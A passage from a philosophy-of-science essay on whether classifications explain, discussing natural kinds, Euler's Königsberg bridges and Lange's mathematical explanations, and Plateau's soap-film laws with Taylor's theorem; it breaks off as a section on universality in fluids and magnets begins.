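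We can then choose which description to use by intervening. If we replace the sodium hydroxide with potassium hydroxide, we still get water but a different salt. The water therefore depends on an acid meeting a base, and the particular base matters only for the salt. Similarly, when someone asks why the lump fizzed, "it is an alkali metal" is a better answer than "it is sodium", because potassium would have fizzed too.

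### Does the table explain by unifying?

The main non-causal account of the table's explanatory value comes from Philip Kitcher's theory of unification. According to Kitcher, scientists explain by using a few patterns of argument again and again to derive many facts. One such pattern for the table might be "Element X belongs to group G; members of G have property P; therefore X has P." A chemist can derive many facts about the elements by filling in X, G and P. Kitcher himself gave the table some explanatory status, but not a causal one.

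Ross is sceptical, partly because chemists do not seem to regard this sort of unification as explanatory. Mendeleev had already brought dozens of elements under one scheme, but he still thought the pattern was unexplained. Kitcher could reply that explanation comes in degrees, and that the modern table and the theory behind it explain more because they unify more. Tellurium is no longer an anomaly in the table, and the theory also covers chemical bonds and the light that atoms give off.

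The problem of direction remains, because we can derive sodium's behaviour from its single outer electron and also derive the electron from the behaviour. Kitcher's answer for the flagpole was that we can derive the sizes of objects, including those that cast no shadow, from how people made them or how they grew, so deriving sizes from shadows adds nothing. This answer is harder to apply to the elements, because every element whose chemistry we know has both a behaviour and an electron configuration. A causal account gives the direction, because removing the electron changes sodium's behaviour, but keeping sodium away from water leaves the electron in place.

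Weber and colleagues still count unification as an additional virtue. Besides asking why lithium conducts, we can ask why lithium, sodium and potassium all do. The answer is that their atoms all have a single outer electron, and we could not learn this from an account of lithium alone. But this shared feature answers the question only because each metal's conductivity depends on it. If the three metals had merely shared a colour, pointing this out would have unified them without explaining why they conduct.

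### Kinds without a single defining property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes chemical elements as many people's paradigm of a natural kind, a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than our interests. Elements are unusually easy to define. Every sodium atom has eleven protons, and no other atom does. Biological species are harder to define, since there may be no inner property that all tigers share and all other animals lack.

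Richard Boyd proposed that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Members of such a kind tend to share a set of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. For a species, the mechanism might include interbreeding, inheritance and the pressures of a common environment. No single property has to be present in every member, so an albino tiger is still a tiger even though it lacks the usual coat.

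Matthew Slater thinks we can leave the mechanism out. He says a kind is useful because its properties form a stable clique, so when we find some of them, we can expect the rest. He compares the properties to a group of five friends at a shopping mall. If you spot three of them, the other two are probably nearby, and you can predict that without knowing what brought them together.

Lemeire, in *The causal structure of natural kinds*, agrees with Slater about prediction but not about explanation. His main example is the polymer, a material whose molecules are long chains of repeating units, and he takes the causal analysis of it from Muhammad Ali Khalidi. The long chains do not pack together neatly, so the material is only partly crystalline, which makes it more rigid and harder to pull apart. The chains are also so heavy that the material breaks down before it gets hot enough to evaporate.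 So "because it is a polymer" is a good answer to why something will not turn into a gas, since it identifies the long chains that cause this.

Lemeire argues that a kind can explain a property in this way only if the kind is associated with a single cause of that property. He calls this the causal homogeneity requirement. If male and female tigers got their stripes through different processes, "because it is a tiger" would not specify which process produced a particular tiger's stripes. For a male, we would have to say "because it is a male tiger" instead.

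Major depression fails the requirement. On one causal model that Lemeire uses, a patient's suicidal thoughts may come from a depressed mood or from feelings of guilt. Both are symptoms of the disorder, so we cannot tell from the diagnosis which one is responsible. This would be true even if every patient had exactly the same symptoms, which would make the cluster fully stable in Slater's sense and the diagnosis an excellent basis for prediction.

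A diagnosis probably doesn't have to meet this requirement to explain something, since by Lewis's standard even "either low mood or guilt" is a little causal information. But a therapist who wants to change the thoughts needs to know which of the two is causing them, and she can't learn that from the diagnosis.

Lemeire limits his argument to kinds that everyone agrees have some causal basis, and he assumes that many scientific explanations are causal. He leaves aside kinds such as elementary particles, whose basic properties may go together without any cause. Every electron has the same mass and charge, and as far as physicists know neither produces the other. Anyone who learns that a particle is an electron can predict its charge, but the charge may have no cause that "because it is an electron" could refer to.

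## The bridges of Königsberg: a walk ruled out by the type of network

In the early eighteenth century the Prussian city of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad in Russia, had seven bridges over the river Pregel. They joined four pieces of land: the north bank, the south bank, an island, and the land to the east between two branches of the river. Residents are said to have wondered whether anyone could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. In 1735 the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed that no such walk was possible.

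Euler's proof sorts networks into kinds, and Königsberg's bridges form a network of a kind that rules out a walk crossing each bridge exactly once. So we can explain why everyone failed by classifying the network, and the classification is a derived one. We had to say what an element's electrons do to get from its group to its chemistry, but we seem to need only a proof to get from the type of network to the failed walks.

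### Euler's theorem

A network is a set of junctions joined by links. In Königsberg the four pieces of land are the junctions and the bridges are the links. Two bridges joined the island to the north bank and two joined it to the south bank. The eastern land had one bridge to each of the other three pieces. The island therefore had five bridges, and the north bank, the south bank and the eastern land had three each.

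Suppose a walker crosses every link exactly once. Whenever she passes through a junction, she uses up two links, one to arrive and one to leave. So every junction with an odd number of links must be where she starts or finishes. A walk has only one start and one finish, so the network can have at most two such junctions, but Königsberg had four.

Euler's theorem also says when the walk is possible. If we can get from any junction to any other, the network belongs to one of these types:

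- It has no odd junctions. The walk exists and ends where it began.
- It has two odd junctions. The walk exists, but it must start at one of them and finish at the other.
- It has four or more odd junctions. No such walk exists.

The number of junctions with an odd number of links is always even. Each link has two ends, so the link counts at all the junctions add up to an even total.

You can find a walk, when there is one, by starting at an odd junction, or anywhere if there are none, and crossing unused links until you get stuck. You can only get stuck at the other odd junction or, if there are no odd junctions, back where you started, because any other junction you enter still has an unused link out. If you have missed some links, each junction has an even number of missed ones, so you can cover them in round trips and insert these into the route.

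Removing any one bridge from Königsberg would have made the walk possible. The two pieces of land it connected would then have had an even number of bridges, and the other two would still have had an odd number. Without the bridge between the island and the eastern land, for example, a walker could start on the north bank, cross the island to the south bank, and return to the north bank by the island's other two bridges. She could then cross to the eastern land and finish on the south bank, having used all six bridges once. Wartime bombing and later rebuilding have changed the layout. Two of the four pieces of land now have an odd number of bridges, so a visitor to Kaliningrad can take the walk.

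The type of network passes the independence test because we can count the bridges at each junction without watching anyone try to cross them all.

### A necessity stronger than causal laws

In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Marc Lange (2013) thinks that the explanation of the failed walks is not causal. He contrasts it with causal explanations, such as that someone was waiting to shoot anyone who tried, or that the bridges were made of a corrosive material. In the first case, a walker could have succeeded if the gunman had left. But with four odd junctions, no change to the walkers, the stone or the weather would have made the walk possible. Even a change to the laws of physics would not have helped. If gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the planets would have moved differently, but the walk would still have been impossible.

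Lange concludes that the failure was more necessary than causal laws could have made it. A "distinctively mathematical" explanation describes a constraint on what any causes could do, whereas a causal explanation describes what the causes at work did.

A defender of Lewis can reply that the theorem still gives negative information about causal histories, because it implies that none of them includes the walk. Lange answers that any fact gives information of this sort. If the cat is on the mat, for example, then no event is caused by its being off the mat. The theorem also applies to processes that are not causal. A spot of light swept over a map of the city cannot trace the route either, although the spot's position at one moment does not cause its position at the next.

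The explanation works only if the bridges stay where they are, and the strength of the stone keeps them there. Lange argues that this does not make the explanation depend on causes, because the question already takes the layout for granted. If a bridge had collapsed halfway through an attempt, the attempt would not have counted as crossing those seven bridges. He accepts that explanations of this kind can mention causes. The number of strawberries is a cause of the mother's failure to share them out, but in his view it explains the failure by making success mathematically impossible, not by being a cause.

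Whether an explanation is causal can depend on exactly what we are explaining. Some cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years, and biologists have suggested that these prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators that also have regular cycles. If their cycles ever coincided, a 12-year cicada would meet a 4-year predator every time it emerged, but a 13-year cicada would meet it only once every 52 years. Lange says that the question of why cicadas have prime cycles has a causal answer, because natural selection produced those cycles. The narrower question of why prime cycles coincide less often with predators' cycles has a mathematical answer.

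Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue that supposedly mathematical explanations are essentially causal. In *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations*, Lange (2025) answers several of their objections, including the charge that he gets his results by manipulating what is to be explained. Narrowing a question seems harmless if people do ask the narrower one, and the people of Königsberg did want to know why the walk could not be done. If they had asked why a particular walker gave up the walk on the south bank at noon, the answer would have had to include her route and her sore feet.

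Lange's example of a double pendulum is even closer to classification. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from another, with both swinging in the same vertical plane. The simplest version has exactly four equilibria, or positions in which it stays put if placed there at rest. In each, both arms are vertical, and each arm can point either up or down. We can find these positions by working out the forces on the weights, which gives a causal explanation.

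But Lange also shows that every double pendulum has at least four equilibria. Two angles fix its position, and each angle comes back to where it began after a full turn, so the possible positions form a surface shaped like the outside of a ring doughnut. Now give each point on this surface a height equal to the pendulum's potential energy in that position. The equilibria are the points where the surface is level, namely the bottoms of valleys, the tops of peaks, and passes like those between mountains. A theorem says that on a surface of this shape

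valleys − passes + peaks = 0,

leaving aside unusual cases in which several passes merge into one. There must be at least one valley and one peak, so there are at least two passes and four equilibria altogether.

The argument also works if the weights are uneven or springs drive the arms. So "because they are both double pendulums" explains why two different devices both have at least four equilibria. If we calculated the forces on each device separately, the match would look like a coincidence. The argument does use Newton's second law to connect energy with equilibrium, but Lange replies that this law sets the framework for every possible force and does not describe any particular one.

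### What would have happened with other bridges

Defenders of the counterfactual account, including Alexander Reutlinger, think the explanatory power lies instead in the answers to what-if questions. In *Explanatory Abstractions*, Jansson and Saatsi (2019) apply the account to a round tour of Königsberg, which has to end where it began and so needs an even number of bridges at every piece of land. In their view, we understand why the tour is impossible because we know what its possibility depends on, and therefore which changes to the bridges would allow it. In the same way, we understand why a pendulum takes two seconds to swing because we know how the time would change if the pendulum were longer.

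Against Lange, they ask us to imagine knowing that the mother's failure to share out 23 strawberries is mathematically necessary, but not which numbers would let her succeed. It isn't clear that we would then have any explanation of her failure. If we learn that 24 would have worked, we have a thin explanation, and it improves as we learn about more numbers, even though her failure is equally necessary throughout.

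Jansson and Saatsi make the same point with an imaginary king who wants to tour his city but cannot afford more than two bridges between any two pieces of land. That leaves several hundred possible layouts. His servants check them all without doing any mathematics, perhaps by playing with models, and find that he can make the tour only if every piece of land has an even number of bridges. They can then tell him why he keeps failing and what to build. Their explanation, like Euler's, applies to bridges of stone, wood or gold and to worlds with other laws of physics. Jansson and Saatsi consider Euler's explanation deeper because it covers networks of any size and so answers many more what-if questions.

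These examples make a good case that necessity alone is not enough for an explanation. They don't show that necessity contributes nothing, because Jansson and Saatsi vary the what-if information and keep the necessity fixed. They would have to vary the necessity and keep the what-if information fixed. Their comparison also leaves out the observation that passing through a junction uses up two links, which many people find the most illuminating part of Euler's proof. Without it, the servants know which layouts allow the walk but not why an odd number of bridges at a junction can prevent it.

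Counterfactual accounts have difficulty with the mathematics itself. If Euler's theorem is part of the explanans, it seems we should ask what would have happened if the theorem had been false. But it could not have been false, and according to Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, any conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. "If 23 had been divisible by three, the mother would have succeeded" is then true, but so is "if 23 had been divisible by three, she would still have failed", and neither is informative.

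Jansson and Saatsi can avoid this by changing only the bridges. In their account, the theorem connects the layout of the bridges to whether a tour is possible, much as the pendulum law connects a pendulum's length to its period, and nobody has to imagine the theorem false. Some philosophers want to say what would follow if the mathematics were different, and they need another theory for conditionals whose "if" clause is impossible.

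### Running the explanation backwards

Suppose the city had rebuilt some of its bridges by 1756, and a woman called Marta then took a walk that crossed every bridge in the city exactly once. Euler's theorem implies that either none or two of the pieces of land had an odd number of bridges that year. But the decisions of the people who built the bridges explain why they were laid out that way, and Marta's walk does not.

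Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, use this example against Lange. The reversed argument uses the same theorem as the original and makes its conclusion just as necessary, so strength of necessity cannot be the reason only the original is an explanation. They construct similar reversals for all of Lange's examples. For example, a pendulum with fewer than four equilibria isn't a double pendulum, but the number of equilibria does not explain why somebody built a different device.

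This problem is similar to the flagpole problem, but not identical. The reversal starts from a city where somebody did take the walk, either a different city or the same one at another time. It cannot start from the failure in Königsberg, because many other layouts also rule out the walk, so we cannot deduce the city's layout from that failure. Similarly, a burst pipe can explain why one kitchen floor is wet, but a dry floor next door does not explain why the neighbour's pipe is intact. In both cases, we have good evidence for a conclusion but no explanation of it. For classifications, this is the difference between using a kind to explain a behaviour and using the behaviour to identify the kind, as a doctor does in a diagnosis.

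Craver and Povich think that facts about the world are needed to give an explanation its direction. These facts need not be causal, and may instead concern what something consists of or how its structure limits what it can do. Craver and Povich accept that mathematics matters, and that every mechanism has to work within the limits of mathematical possibility, but they deny that mathematical necessity alone is enough for an explanation.

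### Where does the direction come from?

Lange's 2013 paper gives a basis for a reply. He considers the argument that planets move in ellipses because each orbit is a set of points whose distances from two fixed points add up to a constant, and such a set is an ellipse. This explains nothing, he says, because having that property is not part of what we mean by a planetary orbit when we ask the question. A contingent fact can appear in one of his explanations only if, in asking the question, we treat it as "constitutive" of the arrangement or task, meaning part of what makes it the one we are asking about. We treat the layout of the bridges this way when we ask why nobody could cross them all, but we don't treat Marta's having completed a walk this way when we ask why the bridges had the layout they did.

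Craver and Povich anticipate this reply and try to avoid it by rewording the question. We can ask why Terry has no trefoil knot (the simplest kind that cannot be undone without cutting) in the shoelace he untied, rather than just in his shoelace, which makes his having untied it part of the question. We could do the same with "the bridges that Marta crossed in a single walk". They even turn the flagpole into a mathematical explanation by building the pole's height, the sun's angle and the straight path of light into the question, which leaves only trigonometry as the explanation.

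Their rewordings are artificial, but Lange still needs a principle to exclude them. The obvious one is that the bridges were there before anyone walked over them and that walking did not put them there. This is the kind of fact about the world that Craver and Povich say he needs.

Jansson and Saatsi argue that the explanation runs in one direction because the layout of the bridges settles whether a tour is possible, but whether a tour is possible does not settle the layout. This works for the full layout but fails for the type of network, which is what the reversal is about. A connected network allows a round tour if and only if every piece of land has an even number of bridges, so each of these facts settles the other. The height of a flagpole and the length of its shadow also settle each other once we know the angle of the sun, so the direction there must also come from something else.

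They give a better answer when they remark that we can change whether a tour is possible only by changing the bridges. We can't change the bridges by first making a tour possible. This does supply a direction, although Craver and Povich would again call it a fact about the world.

Mark Povich later developed his own account in *The Narrow Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* (2018). He says a good theory should account for the necessity in these explanations, get their direction right, and separate them from explanations that merely use mathematics, like that of the flagpole's shadow.

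The account he developed in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* (2021) builds the layout into the explanandum. We are to explain why Königsberg's bridges, which have the layout 5, 3, 3, 3, do not allow the walk. Only the mathematics is then left for this fact to depend on. Povich compares two conditionals:

- If that layout had allowed the walk, Königsberg's bridges, which have that layout, would have allowed it.
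- If that layout had allowed the walk, Kaliningrad's bridges, which do allow it, would have had that layout.

Povich accepts the conditional about Königsberg and rejects the one about Kaliningrad, because a change in what the layout allows would not have moved any bridges. His account therefore accepts the original explanation and rejects the reversal. However, both conditionals begin with an impossibility, so both are automatically true on Lewis's theory, and Povich needs a different theory of conditionals. His account also makes the number of bridges part of the question rather than the answer. This suits a mathematician who wonders about the layout 5, 3, 3, 3, but a mayor who wants to make the walk possible needs to know about the bridges.

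Others look for direction without relying on causes or similar relations. Daniel Kostić and Kareem Khalifa do this for topological explanations, which explain a fact about a system by the pattern of connections in a network. They require that

1. the explanans and the explanandum are at least approximately true,
2. the explanans is a topological property (a mathematical property of the pattern of connections) and the explanandum is an empirical fact,
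3. the explanandum would have been different if the topological property had been different, and
4. the topological property answers the question that people are asking.

Many reversals fail the requirement that the explanans be topological. Kostić and Khalifa discuss work by Helling and colleagues on patients with epilepsy who were starting or reducing medication. The researchers measured how closely the signals from different electrodes on the head matched, and treated this as the strength of the links in a network. On average, the links weakened in patients who responded well to treatment and strengthened in those who responded badly. Kostić and Khalifa take the strength of the links to explain how likely a seizure is. The reversal, which uses the likelihood of a seizure to explain the strength of the links, is not a topological explanation, because the likelihood of a seizure is not a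 property of a network. But it could still be an explanation of some other sort, so the requirement doesn't show why the reversal fails to explain at all.

This requirement does not help with the bridges, because allowing the walk is itself a topological property. Kostić and Khalifa therefore turn to what people are asking. Someone who asks why two of Kaliningrad's pieces of land have an odd number of bridges normally wants to hear about town planning, not Euler. That is true, but only because planners decide where bridges go. If this is why Marta's walk would be a bad answer, then facts about causes still determine the direction of explanation, even if we describe them as facts about what people want to know.

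Holmes (2021), in *Distinctively mathematical explanation and the problem of directionality*, proposes another solution based on questions. Kostić and Pincock (2026), in *Non-causal Explanations of Social and Biological Networks*, find two workable ways to understand a network explanation that covers both friendships and brains, one based broadly on relations in the world and the other pragmatic. In Königsberg, the pragmatic approach seems to depend on the relations in the world for its answer. This does not make the explanation of the failed walks causal, since a fact about construction may determine the direction of an explanation without being what makes it explanatory.

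### Is removing a bridge an intervention on a cause?

If the city council removes a bridge and changes nothing else, the walk becomes possible. By Woodward's test, the layout therefore looks like a cause of whether the walk is possible.

But we normally expect a cause to be distinct from its effect. Flipping a switch turns on a lamp, but an electrician could prevent that effect by cutting the wire between them. Nobody can remove the bridge and then prevent the new layout from allowing the walk. Jansson and Saatsi acknowledge that demolishing a bridge and making a tour possible can be the same event. They leave open whether the dependence is causal, since on their view it explains either way. The dependence resembles the relation between Walt's antibodies and his immunity, which Lewis agreed was not causal.

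One person's failure on a particular afternoon is a separate event, though, and the bridges were there before it. If the council had removed a bridge before a determined walker with a good map set out, she would have succeeded. So the layout was a cause of her failure, in Woodward's sense, and anyone who says "the network has four odd junctions" has cited that cause. Lange can accept all this and still insist that the layout does not explain her failure by being a cause of it.

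In some networks the links are causal connections. An epidemic, for example, may spread quickly because of the pattern of contacts between people, and each contact can pass on the infection. Ross (2021) counts explanations as borderline cases if they cite a system's "causal topology", and argues that the line between topological and causal explanation is less sharp than many philosophers suppose. The Königsberg example may look so clearly non-causal partly because the bridges allow people to cross without causing them to.

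Causes determine both what type of network a city has and which element a piece of matter is. A council can change the type of network by removing a bridge, just as the Joliot-Curies turned aluminium into phosphorus. Causes also connect being an alkali metal to catching fire in water, because the sodium atoms have to lose electrons and the reaction has to give off heat. But it is a theorem that a network with four odd junctions has no walk that crosses every bridge exactly once, and nothing anyone could change would make that theorem fail.

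## Soap films: a theorem that lists every possible junction

Soap films can meet one another in only two ways. Mathematicians proved this by working out every junction that a surface of least area can have, so the classification is derived, like Euler's list of network types. But surface tension constantly pulls on a soap film, so defenders of causal explanation have a stronger case here than in Königsberg. They can say that the theorem only lists the junctions that surface tension can produce.

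### Plateau's laws

In the nineteenth century the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau dipped wire frames into soapy water and recorded the shapes of the films. Away from the wire, he found smooth films that join according to two rules:

- Three films meet along an edge, at 120 degrees to one another.
- Four such edges meet at a point, at about 109.5 degrees to one another (the angle whose cosine is −1/3).

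Where four edges meet, six films meet too, one between each pair of edges. The edges point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron, the solid with four triangular faces, to its corners. A real edge contains a thin channel of liquid, and Géminard et al. describe the 120-degree angle between neighbouring films at an edge as the prediction for the limit in which this channel has no thickness.

Plateau based his list on observation, so someone might still have found a junction that wasn't on it. Cavallotto (2018), in *Sliding minimal cones in the 3-dimensional half-space*, credits Plateau with conjecturing that the list was complete and Jean Taylor with proving it a century later. Taylor published the proof in 1976.

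### What "least area" means

A film's surface energy is proportional to its area, so surface tension tends to shrink the film. The film comes to rest when no small change would reduce its area. We can measure the tension with a sliding wire, without looking at any junctions, so "it is a film of least area" passes the independence test.

Taylor used a definition of an area-minimising surface that goes back to the mathematician Frederick Almgren. We choose a small ball that contains part of the surface but none of the wire. We may bend or stretch the surface inside the ball, or press parts of it together, but we may not tear it or change anything outside the ball. David (2008), in *The local regularity of soap films after Jean Taylor*, calls the result a competitor. If two sheets are pressed together, their area counts once. The surface is area-minimising if no competitor has a smaller area.

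Gravity and air pressure also act on real films, and Taylor's theorem allows for such small disturbances. Halving the radius of the ball reduces the area of film inside it to about a quarter, but reduces the effects of gravity and pressure to about an eighth. Close enough to a junction, these effects are negligible compared with that of area, so the laws hold in foams as well as on wire frames.

### From ten candidates to three

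We can derive the rule about edges by pinching films together. If two neighbouring films meet at less than 120 degrees, pressing them together near the edge replaces two strips of film with one and reduces the total area. So every angle must be at least 120 degrees. Since the angles around an edge add up to 360 degrees, at most three films can meet there, and if three do, each angle is exactly 120 degrees. If only two films meet and they form a corner, cutting the corner reduces the area, so they must be a single smooth film.

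To classify the points, we zoom in on one of them. The films around it look flatter as we do, and in the limit they form a cone, meaning a set of flat pieces that all run out from the point. These pieces cut a sphere centered on the point in arcs of great circles (circles that, like the equator, divide the sphere in half), and the arcs also meet three at a time at 120 degrees. So we need to know which nets of such arcs we can draw on a sphere.

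On a flat sheet, a polygon whose angles are all 120 degrees is a hexagon. Angles on a sphere are larger than on a flat sheet, so a face with these angles must have fewer than six sides. In fact a face with *n* sides covers (6 − *n*)/12 of the sphere. A two-sided face, shaped like the peel on a segment of an orange, covers a third. A triangle covers a quarter, a four-sided face a sixth and a five-sided face a twelfth. The faces have to cover the sphere exactly, so there can never be more than twelve of them. Only some of the possible combinations fit together, and including the plain great circle, which has no corners, there are ten nets:

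- a single great circle, which gives a flat film
- three half-circles between opposite poles, which give three films meeting along an edge
- the edges of a tetrahedron, which give Plateau's four-edged point
- the edges of a cube, a triangular prism, a pentagonal prism and a dodecahedron
- three less regular nets made of four-sided and five-sided faces

The arcs follow the edges these solids would have if they were inflated into a sphere. David credits Ernest Lamarle, Taylor and A. Heppes with showing that only the flat film and Plateau's two junctions minimise area. Each of the other seven can be replaced by a surface with less area.

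The cube is fairly easy to rule out by hand. Take a wire cube with edges of length 1 and stretch a triangular film from each edge to the centre. Each of the twelve triangles has a height of √2/2, so their total area is 3√2, or about 4.24264. Along each line from the centre to a corner, three films meet at 120 degrees, as Plateau's rule for edges requires. But eight of these lines meet at the centre instead of four.

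Now replace the centre with a small horizontal square of side *s*. Four triangles run from the upright wires to the corners of the square, and eight trapezoids run from the horizontal wires to its sides. With the square itself, the total area is

√2(1 − *s*) + 2(1 + *s*)√(1 + (1 − *s*)²) + *s*².

This comes to about 4.24253 when *s* is 0.07, which is less than the area of the twelve triangles, and 4.24487 when *s* is 0.2, which is more. On a cube with 10 cm edges, the best square is about 7 mm wide and saves about one square millimetre of film out of 424 square centimetres. This rules out the twelve triangles, and letting the films curve slightly saves more. The University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute describes the real film on a wire cube as having walls that slope inwards to a small square at the centre.

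It remains to show that no other film separating the four faces of a tetrahedral frame has less area than the tetrahedral cone. The cone's six flat films divide the frame into four compartments, one behind each face. To prove that this area is the least possible, Gary Lawlor and Frank Morgan imagined a steady flow into each compartment, perpendicular to its face and equally fast in all four. Whatever comes in through the faces has to reach the film, so the total reaching the film is the same however the film bends. They chose the speed so that the difference between the flows in any two compartments has size 1. The flow reaching any patch of film is then at most the patch's area. For the flat films it equals the area, because they are perpendicular to the difference between the flows on either side. So any other film that keeps the compartments apart needs at least as much area.

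### Pincock's abstract explanation

In *Abstract Explanations in Science* (2015), Christopher Pincock argues that this mathematics explains Plateau's laws without citing causes. On his account, an explanation can appeal to something more abstract than what it explains. A soap film is an instance of an area-minimising surface, a mathematical object that has no location and exerts no force. Such a surface can have only certain junctions, so soap films can have only those junctions too.

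Pincock compares this to the relation between a type and its tokens, such as the letter A and the many printed A's. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* quotes his remark that the type has the token as an instance, never the reverse. This asymmetry gives the explanation a direction without appealing to causes, which Lange found hard to do for the bridges.

However, everything is an instance of many types, and most of them explain nothing. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* discusses Jill, who stays home from work to look after her baby. She might be an Aries as well as a mother, but only being a mother helps to explain her decision, because mothers earn less than fathers for the same work, which puts pressure on anyone in her position. So an explanation can move to a more abstract type and still be causal. Pincock must also claim that, for soap films, the explanatory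 features of the type are mathematical.

He also admits that it is unclear how abstract and causal explanations could be the same sort of thing. Rice and Rohwer (2021) report in *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity* that he later turned this into a dilemma. Anyone who believes in several types of explanation must say what all explanations have in common, but that common feature then threatens to make them all one type. Rice and Rohwer answer that no single feature is common to all explanations. They propose a list of typical features, such as citing causes or making the outcome expected, and hold that any of several combinations of these is enough for something to be an explanation. The thesis *Model and World* (2017) instead treats dependence as the common feature and distinguishes types of explanation by the type of dependence.

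Both answers allow for an abstract explanation of Plateau's laws, but they leave open whether Taylor's theorem adds a second explanation to the one surface tension provides. Jansson and Saatsi deny that abstraction has its own way of explaining, and they extend an account of causal explanation to cover such cases. For soap films, this means asking what would change the junctions.

### The case for surface tension

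Changing the tension in one of the films would change the angles. Each film pulls on the edge, and three equal pulls balance only at 120 degrees. If one film pulled √2 times as hard as the other two, they would balance with 90 degrees between the weaker films and 135 degrees on either side of the stronger one. If all three pulled twice as hard, the angles would stay the same. So by Woodward's test, the equality of the tensions is a cause of the 120-degree angles, but their overall strength is not.

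The pinching in this argument also happens in real films. Two films that meet at an angle *θ* together pull 2 cos(*θ*/2) times as hard as one film. At 120 degrees this equals the pull of one film. At smaller angles it is greater, so the two films draw out a third between them. The twelve films in the cube are a harder case because, by symmetry, their pulls cancel at the centre. They could in principle stay in that arrangement, but it is unstable, and the slightest disturbance would let surface tension pull the centre out into a square.

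Michael Strevens thinks that we explain something by identifying the features of the causal process that make a difference to it and leaving out the rest. In *The Mathematical Route to Causal Understanding* (2018), he argues that mathematics helps us grasp why some features make a difference and others do not. Our understanding may depend almost entirely on a deep theorem, as with the bridges of Königsberg, while the explanation remains causal. On this view, Taylor's theorem helps us see that the brand of soap and the shape of the frame make no difference to the list of possible junctions, as long as energy is proportional to area.

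Bradford Skow defends causal explanation in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?* (2014), arguing that none of several well-known examples is a non-causal explanation of an event. He widens Lewis's account slightly, so that we can also partly explain an event by saying what it would have taken for an alternative to happen. In *Reasons Why* (2016), he distinguishes the reasons why an event happened from the reasons why those are reasons. For example, a match lit because someone struck it, and the laws of chemistry are a reason why striking it was a reason. Similarly, a soap film has its shape because of surface tension, and Taylor's theorem could help explain why surface tension leads to that shape.

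Some recent work on films attached to wires supports the causal side. Taylor's theorem covers only points away from the wire. In *Boundary Plateau Laws I*, De Lellis and Glaudo (2026) narrowed down the possible junctions at points on a wire that the film covers completely. One remaining candidate was the twelve-film cube cone with a straight wire through its centre, running between opposite corners. They believed this shape minimised area until a large language model suggested a competitor with less area for a related shape, days before they released the paper. *Boundary Plateau Laws II* uses the same idea to rule out the cube cone as well.

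But when they dipped models of these frames in soapy water, with nylon string for the straight wire, the films still formed the cones. They acknowledge that their experiments may have been too crude, but they think it more likely that the true minimum is too close to the cone for anyone to see the difference. For the related shape, the largest reduction in area they could find inside a sphere of radius 1 cm was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ square centimetres, roughly the area that two water molecules cover. For every shape they had already excluded in the earlier paper, the reduction is around 10⁻³.

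If they are right, a shape's failure to minimise area explains why films avoid it only if changing to a better shape also lowers the energy by enough to matter physically. Pincock can reply that real films only approximate area-minimising surfaces, and that scientists idealise everywhere. That's true, but we then need to know about energy, and so about causes, to tell which features of the abstract object the film will share.

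### One film and every film

The theorem doesn't explain why a particular film has a particular junction. On a cube frame, according to *The Beautiful Geometry of Bubbles*, the small square can be parallel to any of the three pairs of faces, and all three orientations obey Plateau's laws. If the square is horizontal, that is because of how someone pulled the frame out of the water or blew on the film.

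A wire octahedron, a frame with eight triangular openings, allows even more variety. Brakke's *Soap Films on an Octahedral Frame* shows five stable films, only one of which, the one with a four-edged point at its centre, has the least area. It also shows an unstable film that obeys Plateau's laws everywhere. Two kite-shaped films meet at its centre, and any disturbance makes one grow as the other shrinks. Taylor's theorem guarantees only that a film's junctions will be among the permitted ones, so to explain why we got one of these films and not another, we need its causal history.

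Why no film has any other junction is a different question. A defender of causes can describe how surface tension would pull apart each of the seven rejected cones. Lewis thought we explain a general pattern by saying what the causal histories of its cases have in common, and this is a good example. But it does not explain why there are only seven cones to reject. That depends on there being no eleventh net, which follows from the geometry of the sphere. Surface tension does not cause this fact, which would hold even if there were no liquids.

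Cavallotto studied films whose edges can slide along a flat wall. He proved that four new types of junction minimise a version of area in which film lying on the wall can count for less, and he conjectures that his list is now complete. His proof lets us explain why a film could keep any of these four junctions. To explain why films on a wall form no junctions outside his list, we would still need to list all the alternatives and find, for each one, a competitor with less area by this measure.

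Skow's thesis is about particular events, so it doesn't cover the absence of other junctions. Strevens does mean to cover general patterns, but he could say that surface tension is still the whole explanation, and that the proof of completeness only assures us that we haven't missed a case. It does, but the list also seems to depend on the geometry itself, whether or not anyone understands it.

In a space with four dimensions, two flat films could cross at a single point, and David gives a pair of perpendicular planes as an example of a cone that minimises area. Nobody has a complete list of junctions for four dimensions, but it would differ from the list for three even if energy were still proportional to area. The list therefore depends on the number of dimensions as well as on surface tension. Woodward himself counts that sort of dependence as non-causal, so by his standard surface tension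 is only part of the reason why no film has any other junction.

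## Fluids and magnets: why unlike systems behave alike

Carbon dioxide is a gas at room temperature, and manganese fluoride is a crystal whose atoms act as tiny magnets. But as each nears its critical temperature, one of its properties shrinks to zero according to the same formula, with nearly the same exponent. Physicists explain this by putting both in one universality class, a set of physically different systems that share large-scale behaviour because their differences do not affect it.

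Taylor's theorem explains why soap films don't form other junctions by ruling them out. A universality class is supposed to explain why different systems behave alike by showing that their differences don't affect that behavior. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a separate way of explaining.

### The shared exponent

Suppose we seal the right amount of carbon dioxide in a strong glass tube, with liquid at the bottom and vapour above, and warm the tube. The liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser. At the critical point, about 31 °C and just over 70 times atmospheric pressure, the two densities become equal and the boundary between liquid and vapour disappears. Water's critical point is at 374 °C and more than 200 times atmospheric pressure.

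Let *t* be the distance below the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature in kelvin. Close to the critical point, the difference in density is proportional to

*t*ᵝ,

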